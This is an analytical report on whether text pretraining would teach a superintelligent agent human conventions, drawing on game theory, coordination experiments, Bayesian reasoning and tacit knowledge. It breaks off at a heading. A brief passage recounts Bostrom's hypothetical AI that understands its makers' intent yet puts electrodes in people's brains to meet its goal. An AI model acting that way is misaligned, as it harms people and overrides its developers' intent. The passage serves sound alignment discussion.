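# Whether pretraining on text gives a superintelligent agent enough knowledge of human conventions

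## What a convention is, and what the claim says

A convention is a shared way of doing something that people could just as well have done another way. Drivers keep to the left in Japan and to the right in France, and traffic flows in both countries. Much of ordinary life depends on conventions, such as how to greet a stranger or whether silence after a proposal means yes or no. A newcomer who knew only what people want could not work these out and would have to learn them.

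Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very large amount of human writing. Some people infer that a superintelligent agent (a hypothetical system that plans and infers far better than any human in nearly every field) would already know human conventions if it were trained the same way. The inference looks weakest for conventions that little has been written about: those that nobody states, hold in only one place, consist of bodily movements, are newer than the training text, or belong to one person or a small group. Whether it holds even for these depends a good deal on what counts as a convention and how much knowledge counts as enough.

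### Lewis's definition

Most philosophical work on convention starts from David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). A recent paper, *Convention for One* (2026), still treats his account as more or less the standard view. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people do well by matching their choices and more than one way of matching would work. Suppose Ann and Bea are walking towards each other on a narrow pavement, and each can keep to her own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass; otherwise they collide. In the table, 1 stands for passing and 0 for a collision, with Ann's payoff first and Bea's second.

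| | Bea keeps left | Bea keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both of the good cells are Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which neither person would gain by changing only their own choice. Suppose Ann thinks that Bea will keep left with probability *p*. Keeping left then earns Ann *p* on average, and keeping right earns her 1 − *p*, so she should keep left if *p* is above one half and right if it is below. Her choice depends entirely on what she expects Bea to do, and nothing in the payoffs favours one expectation over the other. Lepore and Stone single out this feature in *David Lewis on Convention*.

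People's actions can match without being the same. When a phone call drops, exactly one of the two people must call back, and in the Ohio town where Lewis grew up, as Lepore and Stone retell it, the original caller did. Signals work similarly. In the story of Paul Revere, a church sexton hangs one lantern if British troops are coming by land and two if by sea. The opposite code would have worked as well, as long as Revere knew it. *Convention for One* adds that sending no signal can also be a signal, which is how silence comes to have a conventional meaning.

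Lewis's definition concerns a regularity *R* in how the members of a population *P* behave in a recurring situation *S*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the full definition, under which *R* is a convention if the following five conditions hold in every instance of *S* and it is common knowledge in *P* that they do.

1. Everyone follows *R*. On the pavement, everyone keeps left.
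2. Everyone expects the others to follow *R*. Walkers who each kept left out of private whim, with no idea what anyone else would do, would show a regularity and have no convention.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way. Nobody on the pavement profits from a collision.
4. If all the others follow *R*, or all but one, everyone wants the whole population to follow it. Ann keeps left herself and would also like the last stray walker to keep left.
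5. Some rival regularity *R′* exists that nobody could follow together with *R*, and people would have felt the same way about *R′* had it caught on instead. Here *R′* is keeping right.

Common knowledge means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The fifth clause introduces arbitrariness, which makes conventions a hard case for an agent that reasons well but lacks information.

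Taken strictly, this would mean that one person's lapse could end a convention. Lewis's final version, quoted by Southwood and Eriksson (2011) in *Norms and Conventions*, has "almost everyone" in place of "everyone". Critics have since disputed nearly every other part. Several object that real people do not have the endless levels of common knowledge it requires. Another objection, from Tyler Burge, bears directly on what a text can teach. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. They know of no *R′*, yet their words are surely conventional. Burge concluded that a convention's arbitrariness depends on the situation, not on what the participants believe. This seems right. If it is, people can follow a convention without realising that it is one among several, and such people have little reason to write down that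 they follow it.

This report therefore uses a looser definition than Lewis's. A convention is a regularity that solves a recurring coordination problem, persists because each person expects the others to follow it, and has at least one alternative that would have worked as well. *Convention for One* extends the idea to a person who coordinates with her own later self. Its example is Kate, who wakes at night, takes a pill, and tips the bottle over so that she will know in the morning that she has taken it. She needs this signal because she forgets, which answers Andrei Marmor's argument that such cases are impossible because nobody is ignorant of her own past behaviour. For practical purposes, her rule is as arbitrary and binding as any traffic rule. A helpful robot that stood the bottle upright while tidying could cause her to take a second dose.

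### Norms, laws and habits

In everyday English, people use "convention" and "norm" almost interchangeably. Here a norm is a shared standard of acceptable behaviour, upheld by approval and sanction, and only some norms are conventions. *Conventions, Norms and Law* (Verbeek, 2009) offers a rough test based on how people react to a breach. A visitor to London who asks for directions in English is surprised if the other person doesn't speak it, while someone whose partner has been unfaithful feels resentment. In Verbeek's terms, surprise indicates a mere convention and resentment indicates a social norm proper.

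A habit is not a convention, even if a whole population shares it, because nobody's reason for following it depends on anybody else doing so. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri points out that she brushes her teeth whether or not she expects others to do the same. Cases in which several kinds of rule overlap are harder to classify.

Driving on a particular side of the road is the standard example of a convention, though the law and a social norm also require it. The convention would very probably survive repeal of the law, since a driver who expects oncoming traffic on one side has good reason to stay on the other. If all the other drivers switched sides, a sensible driver would switch too, whatever the law required. The law adds formal penalties and the norm adds blame, but neither is needed to explain why people keep to their side once the pattern exists.

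Wearing black at a funeral is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) lists dress codes among conventions, alongside placing the fork on the left of the plate. Southwood and Eriksson use wearing black at funerals as an example of a normative principle, something people think one must do. Wayne Davis argues that conventions of fashion do not solve coordination problems, because people do not usually care what others wear. It is probably best to treat the duty to show respect as a norm, which has no equally good opposite, and the use of black to show it as a convention, a signal much like the sexton's lanterns. Southwood and Eriksson also argue that a norm can persist after people stop following it, but a convention cannot. If nobody wore black any more but everyone still felt that they ought to, the norm would remain without the convention.

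Not stealing is a norm but, on most accounts, not a convention. If everyone else leaves property alone, a thief who can avoid detection gains, so expecting others to comply does not by itself give anyone a reason to comply. There is also no alternative that would work as well, since a society in which everyone steals is worse for nearly all its members. According to Bicchieri, conventions solve games that were coordination games from the start, whereas social norms turn mixed-motive games into coordination games, as long as people expect one another to comply. But rules about what belongs to whom are in large part arbitrary. In Robert Sugden's example, two people want the same object and avoid a fight because each defends what he already holds and yields what the other holds. Another rule, such as giving the object to the older person, would also prevent the fight. An agent could therefore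 know that people condemn theft and still not know that a coat left on a chair reserves the seat.

Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people who expect and want conformity will resent its absence. The two categories therefore overlap heavily in practice, but the distinction still matters for interpreting evidence. Most experiments on what language models know about social life ask a model how acceptable some behaviour is and compare its answer with people's ratings, so they measure norms of appropriateness. A good reasoner could reconstruct many such norms from their purpose. It could work out from what libraries are for that shouting in one is rude, but it could not work out in the same way which side to pass on. High scores on everyday norms are therefore weaker evidence about pure coordination conventions than they may appear, except where the norm itself has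 arbitrary content, as with the colour of mourning.

### What pretraining does

The claim rests on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Developers assemble a corpus, a very large body of text, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give the token that actually came next a somewhat higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the text runs "in Britain, cars drive on the" and the model gave "left" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. Over an enormous number of tokens, this training favors any knowledge that makes human writing more predictable, so the model can learn conventions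 without anyone labeling them.

Much of the text that is useful for learning conventions never mentions a rule. *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, a forum post about making human-level and superhuman AI safe, describes a starving man who takes a carving knife, stops a wealthy-looking stranger in a park at night, and says something. Predicting his next words takes some grasp of desperation and of how robbers talk. Text can convey conventions just as indirectly. A novel whose heroine glances to her right before stepping off a London kerb contains information about British traffic, even if it never mentions traffic rules. Below, a "trace" of a convention means anything in the corpus that would probably read differently if the convention were different, whether or not it states the convention.

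### The claim in four premises

The view that pretraining supplies enough knowledge of conventions tends to appear within arguments about something else, so the following version is a reconstruction.

1. Human conventions leave traces in the corpus.
2. The traces show which convention holds in which setting.
3. A capable enough learner extracts what the traces fix.
4. It can apply in action what it has extracted.

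If all four are true, a pretrained superintelligent agent knows human conventions and can act on them. Superintelligence helps with only the last two. Whether a convention left traces, and whether those traces distinguish one town from the next, depends on people and what they wrote, not on the agent's intelligence.

The second premise is easy to overlook because it sounds so much like the first. A corpus may contain thousands of mentions of people keeping left and thousands of people keeping right, and so plenty of evidence of pavement conventions, without showing which side people keep to in a particular station underpass. The agent needs to know which conventions apply in which settings, in enough detail to cover the setting it is in.

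Applying a convention includes recognising when it applies, so the fourth premise covers this as well as physical skill. In Bicchieri's account, people mostly follow rules without deliberating. They pick up a few cues and match the situation to ones they remember, which brings the rule to mind. An agent could know every rule and still go wrong because it mistook a negotiation for a chat, or a wake for a party.

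Several authors assert parts of this argument, and the "Bitter Lesson" post comes closest to asserting all of it. It holds that models trained on the human record become familiar with basically all aspects of human behaviour, that they understand human wants and values in proportion to the size of their training set, and that a human-level system would probably know human ethics in more detail than any single person does. These claims assert the first and third premises for behaviour and values in general. The post does not argue for the second, and its examples are motives such as greed and deceit, which people share across societies, whereas conventions differ between them. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, another forum post, makes the similar but narrower suggestion that ideas such as one's own fallibility appear throughout human writing because being a limited agent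 is part of being human. Both posts' claims are plausible for what is universal but offer little support for claims about what varies.

Bicchieri gives a reason to doubt even the first premise. Prohibitions such as not staring at passers-by, or not touching people one hardly knows while talking to them, appear in no official code, and she says people can learn them only by trial and error. A successful prohibition also leaves little to observe, since the forbidden thing rarely happens. But she states both rules in print, where a model can read them, so her examples are stronger evidence against relying on official codes than against relying on writing in general.

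### Knowing, caring and being able

None of the four premises concerns what the agent wants. Debates about advanced AI have long separated what a system knows from what it wants. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system with the final goal of making people happy, which it achieves by putting electrodes in their brains. He wrote that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but that what the programmers meant would matter to it only as a means to its goal. The two forum posts make the same distinction. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* calls it "fairly obvious" that the AI would understand that people want it aligned with them, but treats its caring about that as a further condition that its makers have to secure. An agent that knew every convention in a city and broke them all would therefore not count against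 the claim, because its failure would be one of motivation.

An agent can also have good intentions without knowing the conventions, though people notice this less. Researchers often use "intent alignment" to mean trying to do what one's principals want. One view in the field is that this does not by itself guarantee cooperative capability, the knowledge and skill needed to work with others. The pavement table shows this in a simple case. Ann and Bea have identical interests and wish each other well, but they can still collide. Goodwill without the convention can even make matters worse. Verbeek describes two drivers who reach a crossroads together. They crash if neither gives way, and they lose a lot of time if both do, because both stop and then creep forward. A driver who yields to everyone out of kindness, where others expect her to take her turn, causes this delay again and again.

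### Three standards of "enough"

How much the agent must know for the claim to be true depends on the test. The least demanding test is description, which requires the agent to answer correctly when asked which side pedestrians keep to in a given city, or what a pause means in a given negotiation. Passing this test depends on the first three premises but not on the fourth.

A stricter test is whether the agent behaves acceptably the first time it encounters a situation. For example, an agent controlling a delivery robot would have to get through an unfamiliar station at rush hour without blocking anyone or giving offence. It doesn't have to pass for a local, but it gets no rehearsal, so all four premises have to hold for that station. An agent that can describe a bow correctly could pass the first test and still fail this one by timing its bow badly.

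The remaining test is whether the agent notices that it doesn't know a convention and learns it before serious harm occurs. The robot passes if it enters the station without knowing the local rule, realizes this, slows down, and watches the crowd or asks. The agent can do well enough here even if the second premise is false, but it must be able to tell when its expectations are unreliable, and it needs evidence on the spot that would correct them and time to use that evidence. An agent that is confidently wrong fails, even if it would have learned the rule in seconds by looking.

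The answer may well differ between standards, even for the same convention. Bicchieri remarks that anyone who has lived abroad knows that learning the conventions is slow and full of false steps. Competent adults in a foreign country regularly fail on first encounter, and their hosts forgive them because they notice and adjust. Repair therefore seems the fair standard for an artificial newcomer too, at least where a mistake does little harm. A clumsy greeting causes a moment's embarrassment, but driving on the wrong side of the road may leave no time for repair, so the agent needs to know that convention in advance.

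## What reasoning can settle and what must come from data

An agent that plans perfectly can work out whatever follows from people's goals and situation. On the pavement, it can work out that Ann and Bea should both keep left or both keep right. It can't choose between the two by reasoning alone, because every argument for left is an equally good argument for right. Researchers who train AI agents to cooperate have run into this problem in practice, and one of their toy games shows how much reasoning can settle.

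### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two strangers who must each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing if they don't. The players share no labels for the levers, so neither can rely on the other to pick "the leftmost one". The best either can do is pull a lever at random, which scores 0.1 points on average.

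Now suppose that one lever is worth only 0.9 points. Players who choose at random among the nine better levers match one time in nine, so they score about 0.11 points on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can single out from the description of the game, and if both pull it, they score 0.9 every time.

The usual way to train cooperating agents is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. The copies learn together, so they can settle on any of the nine better levers, and the training doesn't penalize an arbitrary choice. Hu and colleagues ran the training 30 times. The agents scored the full point with their own training partners but failed completely with agents from other runs.

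Their alternative, other-play, changes the partner. It uses the symmetries of the game, which are relabellings that leave the rules and payoffs as they were, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Write *J*(π₁, π₂) for the average score when the two players follow strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest *J*. Other-play looks for the pair with the highest value of

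E[ *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and E means the average over the draws. If the strategy is to pull one particular 1-point lever, the relabelling spreads the partner's choice evenly over all nine, and the average score is 1/9. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because no other lever has the same payoff, so the strategy of pulling it keeps its 0.9. In general, if there are *k* equally good options and one distinguishable option worth *r*, the distinguishable option wins whenever *r* is greater than 1/*k*.

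Other-play therefore finds the one solution that a partner could reach independently, which self-play would never find. But it can do this only if that solution remains distinguishable from the others after relabelling. On Ann and Bea's pavement, relabelling turns left into right, so other-play does no better than tossing a coin. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which robots can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Robots that learn to swerve in separate self-play runs crash half the time when paired. Slowing down is the counterpart of the 0.9 lever, since it takes a little longer but doesn't depend on guessing a side.

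Treutlein and colleagues also found a gap in the original proof that other-play is the best possible method. They defined a "label-free coordination" problem, in which independent players agree on a learning method in advance but have no common names for the actions. Other-play can have several best solutions in such a game, and these may be incompatible. Adding a tie-breaking rule makes the method optimal, but the rule is arbitrary and the players have to agree on it beforehand, so the designers need a convention of their own, which other-play was supposed to make unnecessary.

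### Partners who already have a convention

Other-play assumes that the partner is also trying to coordinate with a stranger, but people who already have a convention are not doing that. Suppose everyone in a village has pulled the same 1-point lever for years. A visiting agent that reasons its way to the 0.9 lever scores nothing, and even a random guess among the other nine would do better. Similarly, Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response to a mixed population of self-play partners is to pick a 1-point lever at random, because none of them will ever pull the 0.9 lever.

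This matters for the pretraining claim because most human conventions are already established. When a superintelligent agent enters a city, the people there have long since settled which side to take, so the cleverest solution to the abstract problem may be the wrong one there.

Results from the card game Hanabi give a sense of the size of the problem. Players build stacks of cards together, and each sees everyone's cards except their own. They can tell each other a card's colour or number, but hints are scarce, so players come to read more into a hint than its literal content. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained with one self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".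 Adding other-play, by shuffling the colours during training, raised the average score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. The players averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The test was small, and Hu and colleagues call it preliminary, but it suggests that removing arbitrary conventions helps an agent play with people who have not settled on conventions of their own, or whose conventions stay close to the literal meaning of a hint.

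Training on human text does not remove the difficulty of coordinating when the convention is new. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gave language models a version of the lever game in which the levers are randomly reordered between the two players' views. The players don't know the reordering, but each sees what the other does over repeated turns. DeepSeek V3.2 planned to start with lever 1 and then copy its partner's last choice. That is sensible if the partner keeps choosing the same lever, but two copiers who start on different levers would swap forever. Claude Opus 4.5 scored low when paired with itself but did well with DeepSeek V3.2. In another part of the study, an agent devised a perfectly consistent but arbitrary convention, and coordination failed because another agent was unlikely to invent the same one.

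### Counting the missing bits

Information theory measures missing information in bits. One bit is the information you get from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a town has twenty independent conventions, each with two equally good versions, such as which side to pass on, whether silence means assent, and whether guests arrive early or late. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible towns. An agent that knew everyone's goals and planned without error would still have no reason to think it was in one of these towns rather than another, and it would need 20 bits from outside to find out. If it guessed, it would get ten conventions right on average, and all twenty less than once in a million attempts.

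The agent needs twenty particular bits, and a trillion words about other matters do not supply them. The corpus can seem certain to contain the answer because it is so much larger than twenty bits, which is less than computers commonly use to store three plain English letters.

The figure also assumes that the agent starts with no leaning either way, which is usually too pessimistic. Suppose that general knowledge of the region lets it predict each convention with a justified confidence of 90%. The uncertainty per convention then falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, and the total for the town's twenty conventions falls from 20 bits to about 9.4. The agent would get eighteen of the twenty right on average, and whether that is good enough depends on which ones it gets wrong. It would have only a 12% chance of getting them all right.

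The missing information can also come from the situation itself. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) adds shared attention as a signal, because suppressing arbitrary conventions does not determine what agents should coordinate on when the options remain symmetric. If both agents are attending to the same one of several identical objects, and each can tell that the other is too, that object is no longer interchangeable with the rest.

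### What a few observations add

A small amount of the right evidence helps a lot. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) describes a simulation of ten agents moving around a grid of roads. Each agent earned a point for reaching a goal and lost five for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, self-play produced two incompatible conventions, keeping left and keeping right. An agent trained under one convention did badly among agents that followed the other, although both groups drove equally well.

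They then gave a newcomer a few observations of the group it was about to join, each pairing a situation with what some agent did in it. The newcomer still trained in simulation, but it was now rewarded both for reaching goals without crashing and for assigning a high probability to the observed actions. Twenty observations, two for each member of the group, were enough to get it to drive on the right side of the road. Training it to copy the same twenty without self-play did not produce a competent driver.

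The combination works because planning reduces what the agent has to learn from data. Twenty glimpses of traffic cannot teach an agent how to drive in every situation. But if it can work out the good ways of driving for itself, and can assume that the group uses one of them, it only needs data to find out which one. In principle a single clear observation could be enough, though the method needed more than one, but still very few.

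Their second experiment had far more possible conventions. A speaker had to direct a listener to one of three landmarks using any of 20 meaningless symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, so identifying a group's "language" takes about 12.7 bits. Speakers could learn the language from examples alone, since they only had to match three goals to three symbols. Listeners failed badly when they only copied examples, but did well when they combined a fairly small number of examples with self-play.

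In a third game, two agents could each gather plants for a small, safe reward or hunt a stag for a larger one, which they got only if they reached the stag together. Ordinary training never found joint hunting, because an agent gains nothing by hunting until its partner hunts too. Agents that had observed hunters often learned to hunt together. Unlike the choice between left and right, this choice had a better option, joint hunting, which more effective planning could have found. The partners in all three experiments were simulated and had stable conventions, which makes the newcomer's task easier than it would be among people.

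### Skill without the convention

A strong player can lack a convention that weaker players share. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, studied this in Hanabi. For each card played, one can calculate how likely the play is to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Players who share conventions fail less often than this calculation predicts. Fukushima and Puphal call the difference the convention gap.

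Researchers compared 425 games between people on a public website with games between AI agents at five levels of training. Level 1 agents learned to take hints literally, and agents at each later level could read more into them. The gap was 1.57 percentage points at level 1, 21.68 at level 5 and 26.16 for the human players. Yet the level 5 agents played better than the people, averaging 24.16 points against 18.52.

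Most of the difference between the human players and the level 5 agents came from one family of plays. The site's players use a convention called the finesse, in which a player hints at one card to ask the partner to play another, whose position in the hand they have all agreed on in advance. If the hints had only their literal meaning, these plays should have failed 69.6% of the time after a colour hint, but they failed 5.7% of the time. The level 5 agents hardly ever attempted such plays.

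Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the agents' training method may be unable to represent this kind of hint, so a more capable reasoner might well invent the finesse. It still could not deduce that these particular players use it, or which position they have agreed on, and would need to watch them or read their guide to find out. Because the players publish that guide, a model trained on text could know a convention that a brilliant card player could miss.

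In the same study, however, both the people and the level 5 agents treat a fresh colour hint as an instruction to play the card at once, and the gap for these plays is almost the same in both groups, at about 40 points. The agents trained without human games, so they arrived at this rule separately. Other rules were possible, but this one is useful enough for both groups to find. Some conventions are only partly arbitrary, and an agent that can tell which versions would work best has a head start in learning those.

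### Where reasoning narrows the field

The economist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate when neither a convention nor a difference in payoffs favours one outcome. As *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, they choose a focal point, his term for an outcome that stands out for some other reason. In his best-known example, two friends lose each other in New York City and must guess where to meet. Thousands of street corners would serve equally well, but both think of a famous station and expect the other to think of it too. Later theories explain this differently. In one, people start from what an unreflective person would choose and reason a step or two ahead. In another, each person asks what "we" should do and then does their part.

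Focal points are an exception to the argument from symmetry, but an agent needs data to find them. The lever game excludes them by removing the labels, and Hu and colleagues observe that focal points usually depend on labels that have meaning because of a shared background. An agent has to know, for example, which station is famous and among whom. Human writing contains plenty of this knowledge, and a general sense of what people find obvious can help in many situations that nobody has written about. Pretraining probably supplies much of both.

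In *How could we make a social robot?*, the psychologist Nick Chater (2023) argues that people cope with new situations more flexibly, by "virtual bargaining", in which each person imagines what they would agree on if they could discuss the matter, and then acts as though they had agreed. He illustrates this with an experiment by Misyak and colleagues. Each of three boxes holds either bananas, which earn both players points, or scorpions, which lose them both points. One player knows what is in each box and may put a single token on one of them. The other player then decides which boxes to open.

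If both players know that there is one banana and two scorpions, the sender marks the banana. Six one-to-one codes would carry the same information, but only this one seems obvious. If both know that there are two bananas and one scorpion, senders usually switch at once and mark the scorpion, and receivers open the other two boxes. The token now means the opposite. The experimenters paired players anonymously and at random for every trial, so partners could not build up a habit together. Senders switched much less often when they knew that the receiver did not know how many bananas there were. When both knew that the receiver could open only one box, senders typically went back to marking a banana.

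An agent that could reason like this would need fewer bits of outside information, since it could infer many momentary conventions from the situation and the players' interests. But the method works only if both parties reach the same answer. Chater points out that if one party uses private knowledge, or a clever argument that only they would think of, their imagined bargains will differ. Superior intelligence helps only if the agent uses it to work out what its partner will find obvious. For example, a superintelligent agent might think of an excellent seventh code that no human receiver would suspect.

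Chater doubts that AI systems are close to this. People can assume that others think much as they do, because they have similar minds and upbringings, while an AI system would have to learn human ways of thinking or have them built in. His examples of machine failure come from GPT-3, which answered that a blade of grass has one eye, so they are weak evidence about current models. His point about common ground holds up better, but it is an objection to an agent that lacks a good model of people, and a superintelligent agent trained on human writing might have a very good one. Such a model cannot settle cases where people find neither option more obvious and have simply inherited one.

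### What text can settle

For these inherited conventions, the agent must rely on evidence, and after pretraining its evidence is text. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, shows what text can and cannot contribute. Take a station underpass where pedestrians keep either left (*L*) or right (*R*). Let *D* be everything in the corpus that bears on this particular underpass. What the agent knows about pedestrians in general goes into its prior, the probabilities it gives to *L* and *R* before it considers *D*. The rule says that

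P(*L* | *D*) / P(*R* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *L*) / P(*D* | *R*)] × [P(*L*) / P(*R*)].

The left side of the equation is the odds after reading, and the right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the text would be under each convention. Suppose people in this country tend to keep left, and the agent's prior odds are 70 to 30. If the passengers' choice of side made no difference to anything anyone wrote, then *D* is as probable under *L* as under *R*, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds after reading are still 70 to 30.

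This result does not depend on the agent's intelligence. A better reasoner may calculate the two probabilities more accurately, but if they are equal, it will only find that they are equal. More text of the same kind does not help either, because each additional text multiplies the odds by 1. Pretraining has the same limit, because knowing a convention that has no effect on the corpus would not improve a model's predictions.

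Even a slight difference between the two probabilities changes the situation. Suppose a coffee kiosk stands against the left-hand wall of the underpass, as one walks towards the trains. If people keep left, most of those passing close to it are going to catch a train. If they keep right, most are on their way out. No review of the kiosk mentions which side people walk on, but under *L* a few more reviewers might complain about nearly missing a train. An ordinary reader would learn nothing about pedestrians from these complaints, but a reader who had worked out the geometry could use them as evidence of which side people keep to.

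If each review multiplies the odds in favour of *L* by 1.01 on average, and the reviews are independent, an agent starting from even odds would need about 460 of them to reach 99% confidence. A thousand would bring the odds to roughly 21,000 to 1. Few stations have a kiosk with that many reviews, and the total would count for much less if half the reviewers were copying each other. The agent would also need to be right about the geometry and about commuters, because a small error in its assumptions could easily outweigh a 1% effect. But better inference and wider knowledge can reduce these difficulties.

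A learner that cannot extract the trace of a convention from its training text does no better, in practice, than if the trace were absent. Current models may therefore fail on a convention that a superintelligent agent could recover from the same corpus, so their failures alone do not show that the information is missing.

### How much a superintelligence could infer

The best-known argument that a great deal can be inferred from very little evidence is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. After about six weeks and some four million bits, scientists work out that the bits form a picture of a space with more dimensions than ours. A few more pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and the scientists infer much of that space's physics.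 Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame.

Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to how much can be inferred from data. On average, one more bit can eliminate no more than half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He argues that these limits are far above anything people achieve, so the fact that they exist is no reason to expect them to be low.

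Readers have disputed the claim about the apple for years. In a 2009 discussion titled *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, someone defended it by citing a program that had found physical laws in data. A critic replied that the programmers had told the program to look for conserved quantities, in a situation they had picked because that would work, and that much of the difficulty is in noticing the right hypothesis. Yudkowsky agreed that the program did not support his claim.

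The fullest reply came in 2023 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. He grants that the first frames would rule out a huge number of possible worlds, but he expects the returns to fall quickly, since frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the 2,000 before it. The frames also lack the necessary evidence. Two apples attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, which is far weaker than the push of a light breeze. Their fall would look the same if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship or if the ground pulled on everything. At the end, he reveals that his own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer-generated, and that the software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. In his view, deductions need suitable observations, and no amount of intelligence can replace them.

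Part of this disagreement is about what Yudkowsky meant. He wrote only that the agent would consider general relativity, and titotal attacks the stronger claim that it would find the theory likely, while acknowledging the weaker reading. Defenders of the story also have a good answer to the point about rival theories, which is that the laws of physics can be written very briefly, so a learner that favours simple explanations has some reason to prefer them to more complicated theories that fit the same frames.

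That answer does not apply to conventions. A preference for simplicity can pick out a law of nature from many candidates, but it cannot choose between two equally simple conventions, such as "keep left" and "keep right", or one lantern for land and one lantern for sea. The same difference appears in Yudkowsky's story. His scientists infer the aliens' physics from the pictures alone, but they encounter the aliens' sign for "rock" when the aliens try to teach it to them, and they discover the aliens' network protocols, which are also conventions, only after getting access to the network.

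His point about correlation does carry over. A convention affects who stands where, who bumps into whom and what people complain about, and some of this gets written down. So it is risky to conclude that a convention has left no trace just because no human reader could find one.

### Faint traces and absent ones

A practical test of whether a convention has left a trace in the corpus is to imagine the convention reversed, with everything else unchanged, and ask what text would probably differ. If many passages would differ slightly, the trace is faint, and the claim about superintelligence is stronger because a better learner could recover what present models miss. If nothing would differ, there is no trace, and the agent has only its prior until it gets evidence from elsewhere, such as the people around it.

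A text can show that a convention exists without showing which one it is. For example, a traveller may write that newcomers to a certain station always walk on the wrong side and get shoved. That sentence would read the same whether the regulars kept left or right, so it isn't evidence for either. But an agent that had read it would know to slow down at the entrance and look at which side people use.

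## Conventions that people follow but do not state

Some conventions seem to leave no trace in text because nobody mentions them. When a committee chair makes a proposal and nobody speaks, the members know whether they have agreed to it, but most would struggle to explain the rule to a visitor. Philosophers and sociologists call such knowledge tacit. If much of social life depends on it, an agent could read everything ever written and still misunderstand the committee's silence.

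### Polanyi's face and Collins's three kinds

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells his first example. People can pick a familiar face out of a thousand, but usually cannot say how they do it. A witness can still help the police build a likeness of a man by choosing the drawings of a nose, mouth and hairline that best match the face she remembers. Polanyi used the example to show how much she knows without being able to say it, but her choices also give the police a picture of a man she never described.

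The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but, because of the relations between them, have not. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early type of gas laser. Many scientists who built one from the circuit diagram put its capacitor, which was about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the top electrode. This kept one wire short, which the laser needed to work, but builders could follow the habit without knowing that. The explanation was published only later.

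Somatic tacit knowledge is a skill of the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living or training with its members. Collins and Thorne contrast a salute, which is the same movement every time, with a greeting, which has to change depending on who is present. Someone who uses the same greeting everywhere will sometimes seem to be joking, hostile, mad or foreign.

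The laser example is a weaker objection to the pretraining claim than the greeting example, because an agent that understood circuits could work out that the wire should be short. It could not deduce how a particular group greets its guests, since a different greeting would have worked as well.

A "tacit" convention can mean one that nobody has stated, one that nobody could state, or one that has left no trace in the corpus. People who raise the objection often switch between these meanings without noticing. Only a convention that has left no trace contradicts the first premise, that human conventions leave traces in the corpus.

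People can leave a convention unstated and still show it in what they write. English speakers say "in the morning" but "at night", and few could give a rule for it. Textbooks for foreign learners list such phrases, but a model could learn the convention without them, because it is a convention of language and people follow it when they write.

The committee is a harder case, because its convention governs talk and only some talk gets written down. Suppose silence means assent. In a verbatim transcript, the chair would make a proposal, nobody would respond, and the chair would move to the next item. Members would later treat the matter as settled. If silence meant refusal, the committee would drop the proposal unless somebody said "agreed". A careful reader could learn the rule from a few such transcripts, but not from minutes that record only "The committee approved the budget", because those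 would be the same under either rule.

### Learning from what people do

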